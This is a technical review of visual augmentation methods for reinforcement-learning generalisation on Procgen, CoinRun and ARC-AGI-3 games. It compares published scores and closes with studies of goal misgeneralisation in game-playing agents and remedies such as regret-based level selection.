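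Cobbe and colleagues then kept the training set at 500 levels and tried four ways to reduce overfitting on IMPALA. One was coloured cutout. The other three change the network or its training. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, and batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using averages from the current batch.

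Cutout, batch normalisation, L2 regularisation and dropout each raised success on held-out levels. The paper shows the gains in graphs without exact scores, but dropout helped less than L2, even with twice as much training. Combining cutout, batch normalisation and L2 worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, so the three may address much the same cause of overfitting.

Random actions helped more than any of the four methods. In one version, the program sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In another, training gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. These agents trained for longer, 512 million timesteps, so some of their lead may come from the extra training. But random actions also push the character off its usual route, which makes a memorised sequence of button presses less useful whatever the colours are.

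### Crops and colours in three Procgen games

Laskin and colleagues tested RAD on three Procgen games, with 20 million timesteps and three runs per setting. The table gives average scores on held-out levels after training on 200 easy levels.

| Transformation | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Coloured cutout | 3.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
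| Greyscale | 2.1 | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| Colour jitter | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

Of the nine results for greyscale, jitter and random convolution, seven are below plain PPO and the other two are 0.3 above it, well within the variation between runs. In BigFish, the agent trained with random convolution scored barely above the 0.84 that Keshari measured for random button presses.

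With 100 training levels, jitter raised the Jumper score from 5.2 to 6.1, slightly above plain PPO's score with 200 levels. This is the best result in these tests for a method that changes only colour, but jitter had no advantage over plain PPO when both trained on 200 levels.

RAD's faulty PPO ratio explains some of the drop in performance. Greyscale and random convolution made RAD worse than plain PPO in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, but Raileanu and colleagues found that DrAC matched or beat plain PPO in those games with the same alterations. The RAD table is therefore better evidence against training PPO directly on recoloured frames than against recolouring in general.

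The crop results also have a problem. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* that RAD's released code cut a 64-by-64 window out of a 64-by-64 frame, which leaves the frame unchanged. If Laskin and colleagues used that code for their published runs, something other than cropping raised the BigFish score. However, Raileanu and colleagues wrote a working version that adds a 12-pixel border and cuts a random window from the enlarged frame, and this version also helped a great deal in BigFish.

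### The best transformation in each of 16 games

Raileanu and colleagues tested eight transformations on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 easy training levels and ten runs per game. A colour or texture change worked best in five games: colour jitter in Ninja, Climber and Miner, and random convolution in CoinRun and Jumper. According to their tables, cropping was best in nine games (eight according to the text), mirroring in BossFight and rotation in CaveFlyer.

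In the five games where a colour change was best, DrAC's held-out scores were on average 15% higher than plain PPO's. In the nine games where cropping was best, they were about 54% higher. The 54% assumes that plain PPO scored 1.7 on held-out Dodgeball levels, not the 11.7 in the table, which looks like a misprint. Plain PPO scored only 4.2 on the training levels, and 1.7 fits the paper's overall average much better. Without Dodgeball, the average gain in the cropping games is still about 42%.

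Across 16 games, DrAC scored an average of 138.1 on held-out levels when it used the best transformation for each game, on a scale where plain PPO scores 100. It scored 132.7 when it used cropping in every game. Colour changes, mirroring and rotation together therefore added only 5.4 points. Both averages have standard deviations of about 11, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Neither Laskin and colleagues nor Raileanu and colleagues tested channel permutation, which is colour shuffling in the strict sense. The closest transformations they tested were colour jitter and random convolution, and jitter changes colours less than swapping channels does.

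Raileanu and colleagues list scores only for each game's best transformation, so their tables don't show how often jitter or greyscale lowered the score. They do list scores for network randomisation in every game. It lowered the held-out score in ten games, raised it in five and left it unchanged in Heist.

That count is uncertain because some of the scores are hard to believe. In Leaper, agents trained with network randomisation averaged 3.2 on their training levels and 6.2 on held-out ones, although the same program generates both. In Heist, IBAC-SNI, which adds noise inside the network, scored 4.8 in training and 9.8 on held-out levels. The held-out columns may contain an error, or the researchers may have run those tests differently. Network randomisation also lowered the training scores on average, and those are less puzzling, so it probably did slow learning.

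Choosing the best of eight transformations by their test scores also exaggerates the gains. If none of the eight had any effect, the best would still appear to help by about 1.4 standard errors on average. In Climber, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.8, so ten runs give a standard error of 0.25, and luck alone would add about 0.36 points. DrAC gained 1.4 points there, far too much to explain this way. In CoinRun, however, it gained only 0.3 points, and luck could account for most of that.

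### Higher scores without smaller gaps

The next table gives Raileanu and colleagues' average scores for plain PPO and DrAC in the five games where a colour or texture change worked best.

| Game | Training levels, PPO → DrAC | Held-out levels, PPO → DrAC | Gap, PPO → DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 7.4 → 8.8 | 5.9 → 7.0 | 1.5 → 1.8 |
| Climber | 8.4 → 9.9 | 5.7 → 7.1 | 2.7 → 2.8 |
| Miner | 12.2 → 12.5 | 8.5 → 9.8 | 3.7 → 2.7 |
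| CoinRun | 9.3 → 9.7 | 8.5 → 8.8 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| Jumper | 8.3 → 9.1 | 5.8 → 6.6 | 2.5 → 2.5 |

The gap between training and held-out scores shrank only in Miner. In the other four games, training scores rose by about as much as held-out scores, or slightly more. If recolouring mainly stopped agents from memorising scenery, we would expect held-out scores to rise more than training scores.

Faster learning is the simplest explanation. All agents trained for 25 million timesteps, and an agent that learns faster will be better at both kinds of level by the end of training. But recolouring could also speed up learning because it makes the agent less sensitive to scenery. What the agent learns about pits on a green training level would then help it on a blue one. Cobbe and colleagues similarly found in their Procgen paper that larger training sets often raised even the training score, and they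 suggest that agents were generalising from one training level to another.

Cropping reduced the gap between training and held-out scores more clearly in some games. In Maze, it lowered the training score from 9.1 to 8.3 and raised the held-out score from 5.7 to 6.6, which halved the gap. In Heist, the gap fell from 4.7 to 2.8, and the training score again fell slightly.

Raileanu and colleagues also directly tested how sensitive agents were to the background. They gave training frames a background from a different Procgen game and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The average was 0.25 for plain PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC, the version that chooses its transformation during training. By this measure, the UCB-DrAC agents were about a third less sensitive than plain PPO, but the background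 still affected them considerably. Many of them had trained mainly on cropped frames, so colour changes can't explain the whole reduction.

### When the held-out levels also have new themes

The ranking of cropping and colour changes reverses when the scenery is unfamiliar. Laskin and colleagues repeated the larger CoinRun test from the network randomisation paper, in which the layouts and all the themes are new. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout all improved success on the new levels more than cropping did.

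Jumper and CoinRun are both platformers, and Laskin and colleagues describe CoinRun as the simpler of the two. In Jumper, with 200 training levels and shared artwork, none of their transformations beat plain PPO. They attribute this to the new map layouts, which may require an agent with memory. The two games differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that colour changes help much more when the test levels have new colours.

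A low rank on Procgen is therefore weak evidence against using visual randomisation in a game whose later levels introduce new scenery. Procgen results are more relevant to a game that reuses the same scenery in new arrangements.

### Mixing frames from different levels

Wang, Kang and colleagues argue that recolouring or cropping a frame produces only a slight variation on the same moment of play. Their alternative, mixreg, blends two frames that usually come from different levels and blends their training targets in the same proportion:

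mixed frame = λ · frame₁ + (1 − λ) · frame₂

mixed target = λ · target₁ + (1 − λ) · target₂

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the value targets of the two frames are 4.0 and 9.0. The target for the mixed frame is then 0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 9.0 = 5.5. Actions such as jumping can't be averaged, so the program uses the recorded action from the frame with the larger share. At the recommended setting, one frame supplies at least 90% of the picture in about two-thirds of the mixtures.

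Mixreg blends frames from two levels along with their targets, which encourages the network's predictions to vary smoothly between levels. Blending the frames without their targets brought no improvement in some games. A photographic overlay also blends two pictures but leaves the target unchanged, so the agent learns to ignore the photograph.

Mixreg shares a weakness with RAD in that the PPO ratio may not start at 1. The new probability comes from the mixed frame, while the old one is a blend of the probabilities for the two original frames, and the two can differ.

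Wang, Kang and colleagues trained on 500 hard levels of six games for 200 million timesteps, with three runs per setting. Mixreg clearly beat plain PPO, but coloured cutout, cropping and random convolution did worse than mixreg and sometimes worse than plain PPO. The poor result for cropping conflicts with Raileanu and colleagues' tests. The difference might come from the harder levels, the longer training or the crop itself, which in Wang, Kang and colleagues' tests enlarges the frame to 75 by 75 pixels before cutting out the window.

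Raileanu and colleagues compared mixreg with their own methods on 200 easy levels. They also included Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which does not change the frames but chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them. Plain PPO scores 100 in every column, and the median shows the result for a typical game.

| Method | Training levels, mean | Held-out levels, mean | Held-out levels, median |
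|---|---|---|---|
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| PLR | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
| RAD, best transformation per game | 109.1 | 131.3 | 114.2 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 | 114.0 |
| DrAC, best transformation per game | 119.6 | 138.1 | 118.5 |

The medians are much lower than the means because a few games with very low PPO scores produce very large percentage gains. In BigFish, for example, DrAC's score of 8.7 is more than double PPO's 4.0. In a typical game, the best transformation improves on PPO by somewhat under 20%.

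PLR and altered frames seem to help in different ways. Raileanu and colleagues cite a result in which PLR combined with UCB-DrAC beat plain PPO by 76%. The separate gains of 28% and 40% would give 79% if they multiplied, so combining the methods lost little of either gain.

### Swapping features inside the network

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduces CLOP, which works on the output of the last convolutional layer. Each position in that grid describes a patch of the screen, such as one containing an enemy. During training, CLOP goes through the positions in random order and, with a set probability, swaps each with a direct neighbour. All the numbers that describe a patch move together, so an enemy is still represented as an enemy, but slightly out of place. CLOP affects only the policy, not the value estimate, and is switched off during testing.

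CLOP is more like a crop than a colour change because it changes where things are rather than how they look. Unlike a crop, it moves neighbouring features in different directions. The idea is that if jumping is right in one situation, it will usually still be right when the objects have moved a little.

After training on 200 easy levels, CLOP raised held-out scores in 13 of the 16 games and lowered them in CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder. The average gain over plain PPO was about 40%, but more than half of that came from BigFish, where the score rose from 4.3 to 19.2. The median gain was 14%.

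CLOP's average training score rose by only about 4%, and the gap shrank in every game except Leaper, so faster learning explains much less of CLOP's benefit than of jitter's. Cropping was the best transformation for DrAC in the four games with the largest percentage gains from CLOP, which were BigFish, Dodgeball, Heist and Leaper. This supports the idea that tolerance to small changes of position matters more in these games than tolerance to colour changes. Plunder doesn't fit this pattern, because it gained from cropping but lost from CLOP.

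In a separate test on three games with 500 hard levels, ordinary and coloured cutout often did worse than plain PPO, while CLOP did better. Coloured cutout had helped in the original CoinRun experiments, so whether it helps evidently depends on the game.

CLOP's scores are hard to compare directly with those of RAD or DrAC. Bertoin and Rachelson trained their own PPO agents, which averaged 36.1 on held-out StarPilot levels. Raileanu and colleagues' PPO agents averaged 24.7 with the same number of training levels and timesteps, and DrAC with their best transformation averaged 29.5. The difference between the two PPO averages is more than twice the gain from that transformation. The CLOP paper still lists the earlier scores for RAD and network randomisation beside its own. Comparing gains over each paper's own PPO agents is fairer than comparing raw scores.

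The same table includes IDAAC, a later method by Raileanu and Fergus that separates the policy from the value estimate and leaves the frames unaltered. IDAAC scored 18.5 in BigFish and 23.3 in Plunder, compared with 9.9 and 8.5 for RAD with its best transformation. Again, the set-ups may differ, but such a large gap suggests that the value estimate did more harm in those two games than RAD's transformations could correct.

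### Learned styles

Jitter and random filters apply random changes that don't depend on the agent. In *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ahn and Park (2022) instead train a generator to find style changes that disrupt the agent's play, while the agent learns to play despite them. This should waste less training on changes the agent can already handle, and it removes the need to choose a transformation for each game. They report results on Procgen that match or exceed those of earlier methods.

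Another method, Thinker, groups the agent's recorded play into clusters and redraws frames from one cluster in the visual style of another. *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization* (2022) tests it on Maze, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball and Jumper with 200 easy levels, against plain PPO and RAD with coloured cutout.

Coloured cutout is an undemanding baseline in those games. In Raileanu and colleagues' tests, cropping worked best in Maze and Dodgeball, rotation in CaveFlyer and random convolution in Jumper. Beating cutout would therefore not show that learned styles are better than a well-chosen simple transformation. Like jitter, both style methods also leave the set of training layouts unchanged.

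### Larger networks and recent Procgen results

IMPALA's lead over the small network in CoinRun suggests that changing the network can help as much as altering the frames. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of filters in each IMPALA layer. The larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while the small network almost completely failed to learn.

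Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave the network several consecutive frames, used filters that extend across time as well as space, and increased the number of filters. The optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.36. If scores above 1 count as 1, the average score rose by about half, from 0.42 to 0.64. They used the same training settings for every game, which avoids the problem of picking the best transformation for each one. But they also used a newer learning algorithm, so the changes to the network may not account for all of the improvement.

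None of Jesson and Jiang's changes randomises colour. They describe the changes as complementary to most existing methods, so a designer could use a larger network and visual randomisation together. However, recolouring may add little to a network that already generalises well, since combining remedies in CoinRun brought only a small benefit.

Recent Procgen studies have also mostly looked for gains from changes other than random colours, and each of the three here got its main improvement from such a change. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) varies frame size from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels and compares two network designs on all 16 games. Zelezetsky and colleagues' latent space perturbation, which doesn't alter the pixels, beat RAD in four of five games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) changes the demonstrations an agent learns from. These studies use different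 games, frame sizes and training data, so their scores can't be ranked against each other.

### A view centred on the character

An experimenter can also change the viewpoint permanently instead of at random. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues did this in two-dimensional arcade games from GVGAI, a framework for testing general game-playing programs. They shifted the picture to follow the character, rotated it and cropped it. Their agents generalised better to unseen levels in tests that included both human-designed and program-generated levels.

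On a full map of 10 by 10 cells, a wall directly to the character's right can appear in 90 different places. If the view is always centred on the character, the wall always appears in the same place, and what the agent learns from one such wall applies to the other 89. Rotating the view so that the character always faces upwards also makes a wall directly ahead look the same whichever of the four directions the character faces on the map.

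Random cropping shows the agent the same scene in many positions, and the agent has to learn during training to respond to them in the same way. Centring the picture on the character removes most of that variation before the network receives the picture. It also avoids the failure in Cherepanov and colleagues' platformer, where random crops sometimes cut out the character. However, a close view may hide the goal. CoinRun already centres its picture on the character, so centring can help less there.

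### Mazes and the need to explore

Agents can still fail on new mazes when the view is centred on them. In their CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents on RandomMazes, a visually simple game in which every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. The agent has memory and sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92.1% of those mazes but only 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the figures were 99.2% and 87.5%. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

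The game has little scenery to memorise, so most of this gap must come from the layouts. IMPALA closed most of its gap in CoinRun, a game with far more varied artwork, with only about 4,000 levels. A network that was perfectly invariant to colour would presumably have had about as much difficulty with new mazes.

In Heist, a Procgen maze game with locked doors, a large percentage gain can still leave an agent only slightly better than random play. Raileanu and colleagues' best transformation, cropping, raised the held-out score from 2.4 to 4.0, a gain of 67%. But random button presses average 3.15 on held-out levels, according to Keshari, so the agent went from slightly below random play to slightly above it. Keshari also found that training PPO for 25 million timesteps instead of 8 million raised the score on training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play earns there, but did not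 change the held-out score.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* calls Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalisation and says most earlier results were only slightly better than a random walk. This is another reason to doubt the near-perfect scores on held-out levels that Raileanu and colleagues list for IBAC-SNI in both games.

In an unfamiliar maze, an agent may need to search. Suppose it reaches a junction with three corridors, only one of which leads to the goal. A policy that commits to one guess succeeds a third of the time, and otherwise it may push against the wall of a dead end until time runs out. A policy that turns back and tries the other corridors eventually reaches the goal. Recolouring the walls doesn't teach an agent to do this, because it can learn the right corridor in the training mazes without ever having to turn back.

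*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) introduces ExpGen, a method that trains several policies to earn reward and one more to explore as widely as possible. On a new level, the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when they agree on the next action. When they disagree, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar, it takes a step chosen by the exploring policy.

ExpGen works because exploration carries over to new levels better than reward-seeking does. The proposed explanation is that the best way to explore a maze doesn't depend on where the goal is, while the best route to the goal does, so an agent can memorise that route for each training maze. This is invariance to the reward rather than to appearance, so changing the colours would not produce it.

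An exploratory step in a platform game may end in a pit, whereas a wrong turn in a maze only wastes time. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* suggests weighing the possible loss before each exploratory step. It also leaves open how to handle Dodgeball, which might need exploration combined with a different method for invariance, or another approach entirely.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* applies a similar idea to imitation. The demonstrators can't see all the information about the task, so they have to search for the solution, and the agent learns to copy their searching. The researchers collected 4,000 demonstrations from 200 training levels. Agents came close to the maximum score on the training mazes whether they copied blindfolded or fully informed demonstrators, but those that copied blindfolded demonstrators did better on new mazes.

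## When colour matters to the task, and when other misleading cues remain

Visual randomisation relies on the right action staying the same when the colours change. Some games use colour to mark what is safe, valuable or locked, so shuffling can remove information the agent needs. Cues other than colour can also mislead an agent. For example, it may learn to head for a certain place instead of the object that earns the reward, and it can keep doing so however often the colours change.

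### The price of shuffling a colour that matters

Suppose a game shows two tiles of the same shape, one green and one red, in random positions. The green tile is worth 1 point and the red one is worth nothing. Each episode has ten choices, so an agent that has learned to choose green scores 10 points.

Now suppose that at the start of each episode, the training program swaps green and red with a 50% chance and keeps those colours until the episode ends. An agent without memory can't tell which tile gives a point, so it scores 5 points on average. An agent with memory can guess once, see whether it earned a point and choose correctly the other nine times. It scores 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points on average.

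The agent loses the half point while finding out what the colours mean in this episode, and the loss grows with the number of colours. With four tiles in four shuffled colours, one of which gives a reward, the agent with memory makes 1.5 wrong guesses and scores 8.5 points on average.

Memory would not help if choosing the wrong tile ended the episode. The agent with memory would earn 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5, and an agent without memory could do just as well by always choosing green. Memory would also not help if the program redrew the colours before every choice.

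These figures assume that nothing else on the screen reveals which shuffle was applied. If the program permutes the three colour channels and the sky is always (100, 150, 250) before the shuffle, each of the six channel orders produces a different sky colour. Even an agent without memory could then learn to tell from the sky which tile was originally green. With a random palette permutation, the sky would be much less useful, because its new colour doesn't show which colours replaced green and red.

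### Matching colours and fixed meanings

In a game where a red key opens a red door and a blue key opens a blue door, the agent only needs to know whether two colours are the same. A permutation that turns red into green produces a green key and a green door, which still match. But if red always means deadly, the same permutation destroys that meaning, because the deadly objects are now green.

The game ls20, played on the 16-colour grid that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, has levels based on matching. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) explains that the player activates the exit door by using a special object to change a key's shape, and that level 3 adds colour to the key's properties. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes the task as matching the target's colour, shape and rotation and reaching it before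 the energy runs out.

Suppose the key is blue and the target is orange, and a permutation turns blue into green and orange into pink. The player now has to turn a green key pink, but the rule and the button presses are the same. The matching rule would still hold even if the palette changed at every level, though the player would have to relearn what the energy refills looked like.

The program that plays the game can also rely on colours having fixed meanings. Sawtell-Rickson wrote partial solutions by hand, including a function that counted the steps left by looking for single purple pixels in the top few rows. A new palette would break that function, even though the game itself would be unchanged.

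Whether matching survives depends on how the program changes the colours:

| Change | A red key opens a red door | Red is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| One palette permutation per episode | Preserved | Lost, but an agent with memory can relearn it |
| New palette permutation for every frame | Preserved only within a frame | Lost |
| Greyscale | Preserved, but a wrong door may match too | Lost if a safe colour has the same shade |
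| A separate random colour for every object | Lost | Lost |

The last row describes a risk of randomising inside the game engine. An engine that randomises the key's and door's colours independently removes the only sign that they belong together.

Lee and colleagues argue that objects of the same colour still match after passing through their random filters, and they give a key-and-door puzzle from DeepMind Lab as an example. This is exactly true only inside areas of uniform colour. The filters mix colours at edges, so a tiny key on a pale floor might come out slightly different from a door of the same original colour in a dark wall.

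### Gold coins and silver coins

Lee and colleagues also tested a task in which colour appeared to have a fixed meaning. They modified CoinRun so that the agent had to collect good objects, such as gold coins, and avoid bad ones, such as silver coins. They trained agents in one layout and tested them in the same layout with new backgrounds.

The agents trained with random filters learned the task, even though a random filter can make gold look blue in one round of training and grey in the next. They also did much better than plain PPO against the new backgrounds.

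Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the agents could use other information, such as location. Because the layout never changed, each coin was always in the same place. An agent could learn to jump for the coin after a certain obstacle and avoid the next coin without knowing which was gold. The filters don't move anything, so this strategy would still work with them.

Other explanations are possible. A tenth of the filters leave the picture unchanged, so the agents sometimes saw real gold and silver. They might also have worked out a filter's effect from familiar objects, as in the sky example. Swapping the gold and silver coins would test the location explanation, since an agent that relied on location would then collect the silver ones. The published test changed only the background, so it is good evidence that the agents could ignore new scenery but very weak evidence that they could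 tell gold from silver.

Lee and colleagues accept that their method would fail in the extreme case where good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour, as they do in the two-tile game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can get the full reward by running right and ignoring the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents in this version and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

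Success rates can hide the problem, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected 59.1% of the coins, while a simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected 55.5%. The 3.6-percentage-point difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits.

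Colour shuffling would probably not have prevented this. The coin would still be at the end of every recoloured training level, so running right would still earn the full reward. The artwork already varied between levels in these experiments, and the agents learned to run right anyway. Shuffling might make the problem slightly worse, since the coin's colour would vary while its position stayed constant.

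The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value function had learned to predict a reward beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's predictions for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, even though the predicted value was highest just before the wall. Recolouring the wall would leave its outline and position unchanged, so it might not remove the wall as a cue either.

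### Yellow lines and yellow gems

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that position was not a useful cue. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to look for yellow and ignore shape.

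Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at this result and found that the original objects differed in more than colour and shape. When the game shrank its picture to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent received, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They redesigned both objects, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents.

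Most agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. The agents in each comparison differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The colour channels may explain this. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background through either the red or the green channel. If an agent uses only the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, so the agent goes for it. A red line is invisible in that channel, so the agent goes for the yellow gem instead. An apparent preference for shape or colour can therefore depend on which channel the network happened to use.

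To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a green line and a red one. The agents' preference between the two lines explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channels therefore account for much of the behaviour, but evidently not all.

With colour shuffling, the agent might still have chosen the yellow gem over the red line. Permuting the channels turns the yellow line magenta or cyan in two-thirds of episodes. An agent that used only the green channel would miss a magenta line on a black background, so it would have to learn to use more than one channel. But the line would still be bright in exactly two channels in every episode, like the yellow gem and unlike the red line.

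A full palette permutation would sometimes make the training line red, which should remove any special preference for yellow. The agent would still not need to learn the shape, because the line was the only goal-like object in each training maze and going to it would earn full reward. To make shape necessary, the designer could add a gem that gives no reward and randomise its colour independently of the line's. If the designer had wanted the agent to seek yellow objects, shuffling would remove the cue it needed.

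### Keeping the colours that matter

One remedy is to leave some training frames unaltered. In the two-tile game, suppose a tenth of the episodes keep their original colours and the colours are swapped in half of the rest. The green tile then gives the reward in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of episodes. An agent without memory has a slight reason to choose green, and if it learns to do so, it will score all 10 points when the game has its original colours.

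A 55% chance is a weak signal, though, and the agent may take a long time to learn from it. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the share of clean frames for difficult colour-based tasks. They chose a one-tenth share for CoinRun based on a test in which colour had no fixed meaning, so that figure is a poor guide to the share these tasks need.

Recolouring only irrelevant objects is safer when the designer knows which colours matter. With a sixteen-colour palette, the program could keep green and red fixed and still permute the other fourteen in about 87 billion ways. The agent in the two-tile game would keep the colour information it needs. This works less well if the game also uses the same green for hills, since the hills would stay green.

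An agent may also rely more on whatever keeps its colour. The cutout agents in Cherepanov and colleagues' platformer may have done this with the cyan ground. A designer should therefore fix a colour only if it will stay the same in the levels where the agent will play.

Memory helps when a colour has a meaning within an episode but not between episodes, as in the version of the tile game worth 9.5 points. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since it comes from robots that used memory to adjust to varied physics. But memory can't undo a fatal first guess, and it gives an agent another way to recognise its training levels.

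### Masking a cue

Masking covers part of the screen so that the agent can't use it. Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard in *Sonic*, which helped modestly. Rudakov and colleagues used masks to recognise repeated states in a program that explores ARC-AGI-3 games without any training and keeps a map of the states it has visited. The games display a count of the steps left before the level restarts, so without a mask, the same position would look like a new state after every move. Masking the probable status bars greatly reduced the number of states.

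The program has to guess which parts of the screen are status bars, and it may be wrong. In games controlled by clicking, it therefore tries those parts last instead of ruling them out.

A mask can also hide something the agent needs. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where keys open chests and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio. The agents went out of their way to collect every key, including those they didn't need. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

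Covering the inventory would stop that last mistake, but an agent without memory then couldn't tell whether it was carrying a key. Masking also wouldn't stop the agent from collecting too many keys in the maze, and no mask could hide that the CoinRun coin is always on the right.

### Separating the cues during training

When position is the misleading cue, the obvious remedy is to move the goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. A smaller change had a similar benefit in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed.

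A few training levels that separate the misleading cue from the goal aren't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that control a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In one game the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. With ordinary domain randomisation, agents in the corner game learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was outside the corner in about 10% of training levels. In the dish game, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1% of levels.

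Rare exceptions have so little effect because they barely change the average score. Suppose the cheese is away from the dish in 1% of levels, and a mouse that always runs to the dish scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, only 0.01 below that of a perfect mouse, so the mouse may stop improving before training corrects the mistake.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore chose training levels by regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own score. In the example, regret is 0 on most levels and 1 on the rare ones, so the program picks the rare ones much more often. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods went to the cheese when it was away from the corner in only 1% of levels.

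These methods can only use exceptional levels that they encounter or create, and they need a good estimate of the best possible score. In a keys-and-chests game, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's past scores. With exact values, which required a program that could solve each level, it worked at every nonzero share of exceptional levels tested, down to 0.001%.

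The agents in all three games received grids of yes-or-no values instead of coloured pictures. They learned the wrong goals even though they had no colours to memorise, so colour shuffling could not have helped them.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their agent used 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins to form two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training, either reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. A person then compared an example image for each and chose the coin. After further training on its own estimate of the coin reward, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins. An agent that pursued both goals, without the person's answer, collected 65.4%.

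This is a clear improvement on 59.1%, though the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The agent also needed access to the new kind of level before the test, and the algorithm is proprietary. A person can settle the matter this way only if the algorithm has already found the right hypothesis.

### Testing one cue at a time

The most direct way to find out what an agent has learned is to test it where two cues conflict. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, could be offered a red diamond and a blue cross. Brown and Young ran this kind of test with 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair. The agents preferred shape on average, but their preferences varied widely. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

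Therefore, neither colour nor shape is the stronger cue in general. Picture size may also partly explain the disagreement with the yellow-line experiment, since Brown and Young gave their agents frames of 128 by 128 pixels, which make shapes easier to see.

The random seed can also affect which cue an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Just one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while moving competently through the maze. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed, so their average results are more reliable than the results for any one agent. A designer who tests one trained agent may find a different preference after retraining it with another seed.

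Agents can also keep preferences from earlier training. Brown and Young found this when they trained 96 agents on one goal and then on another, even when those preferences were irrelevant to the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the new feature. If the same holds for scenery, adding colour shuffling late in training may not fully remove a preference for the original colours, so the test should include those colours as well as new ones.
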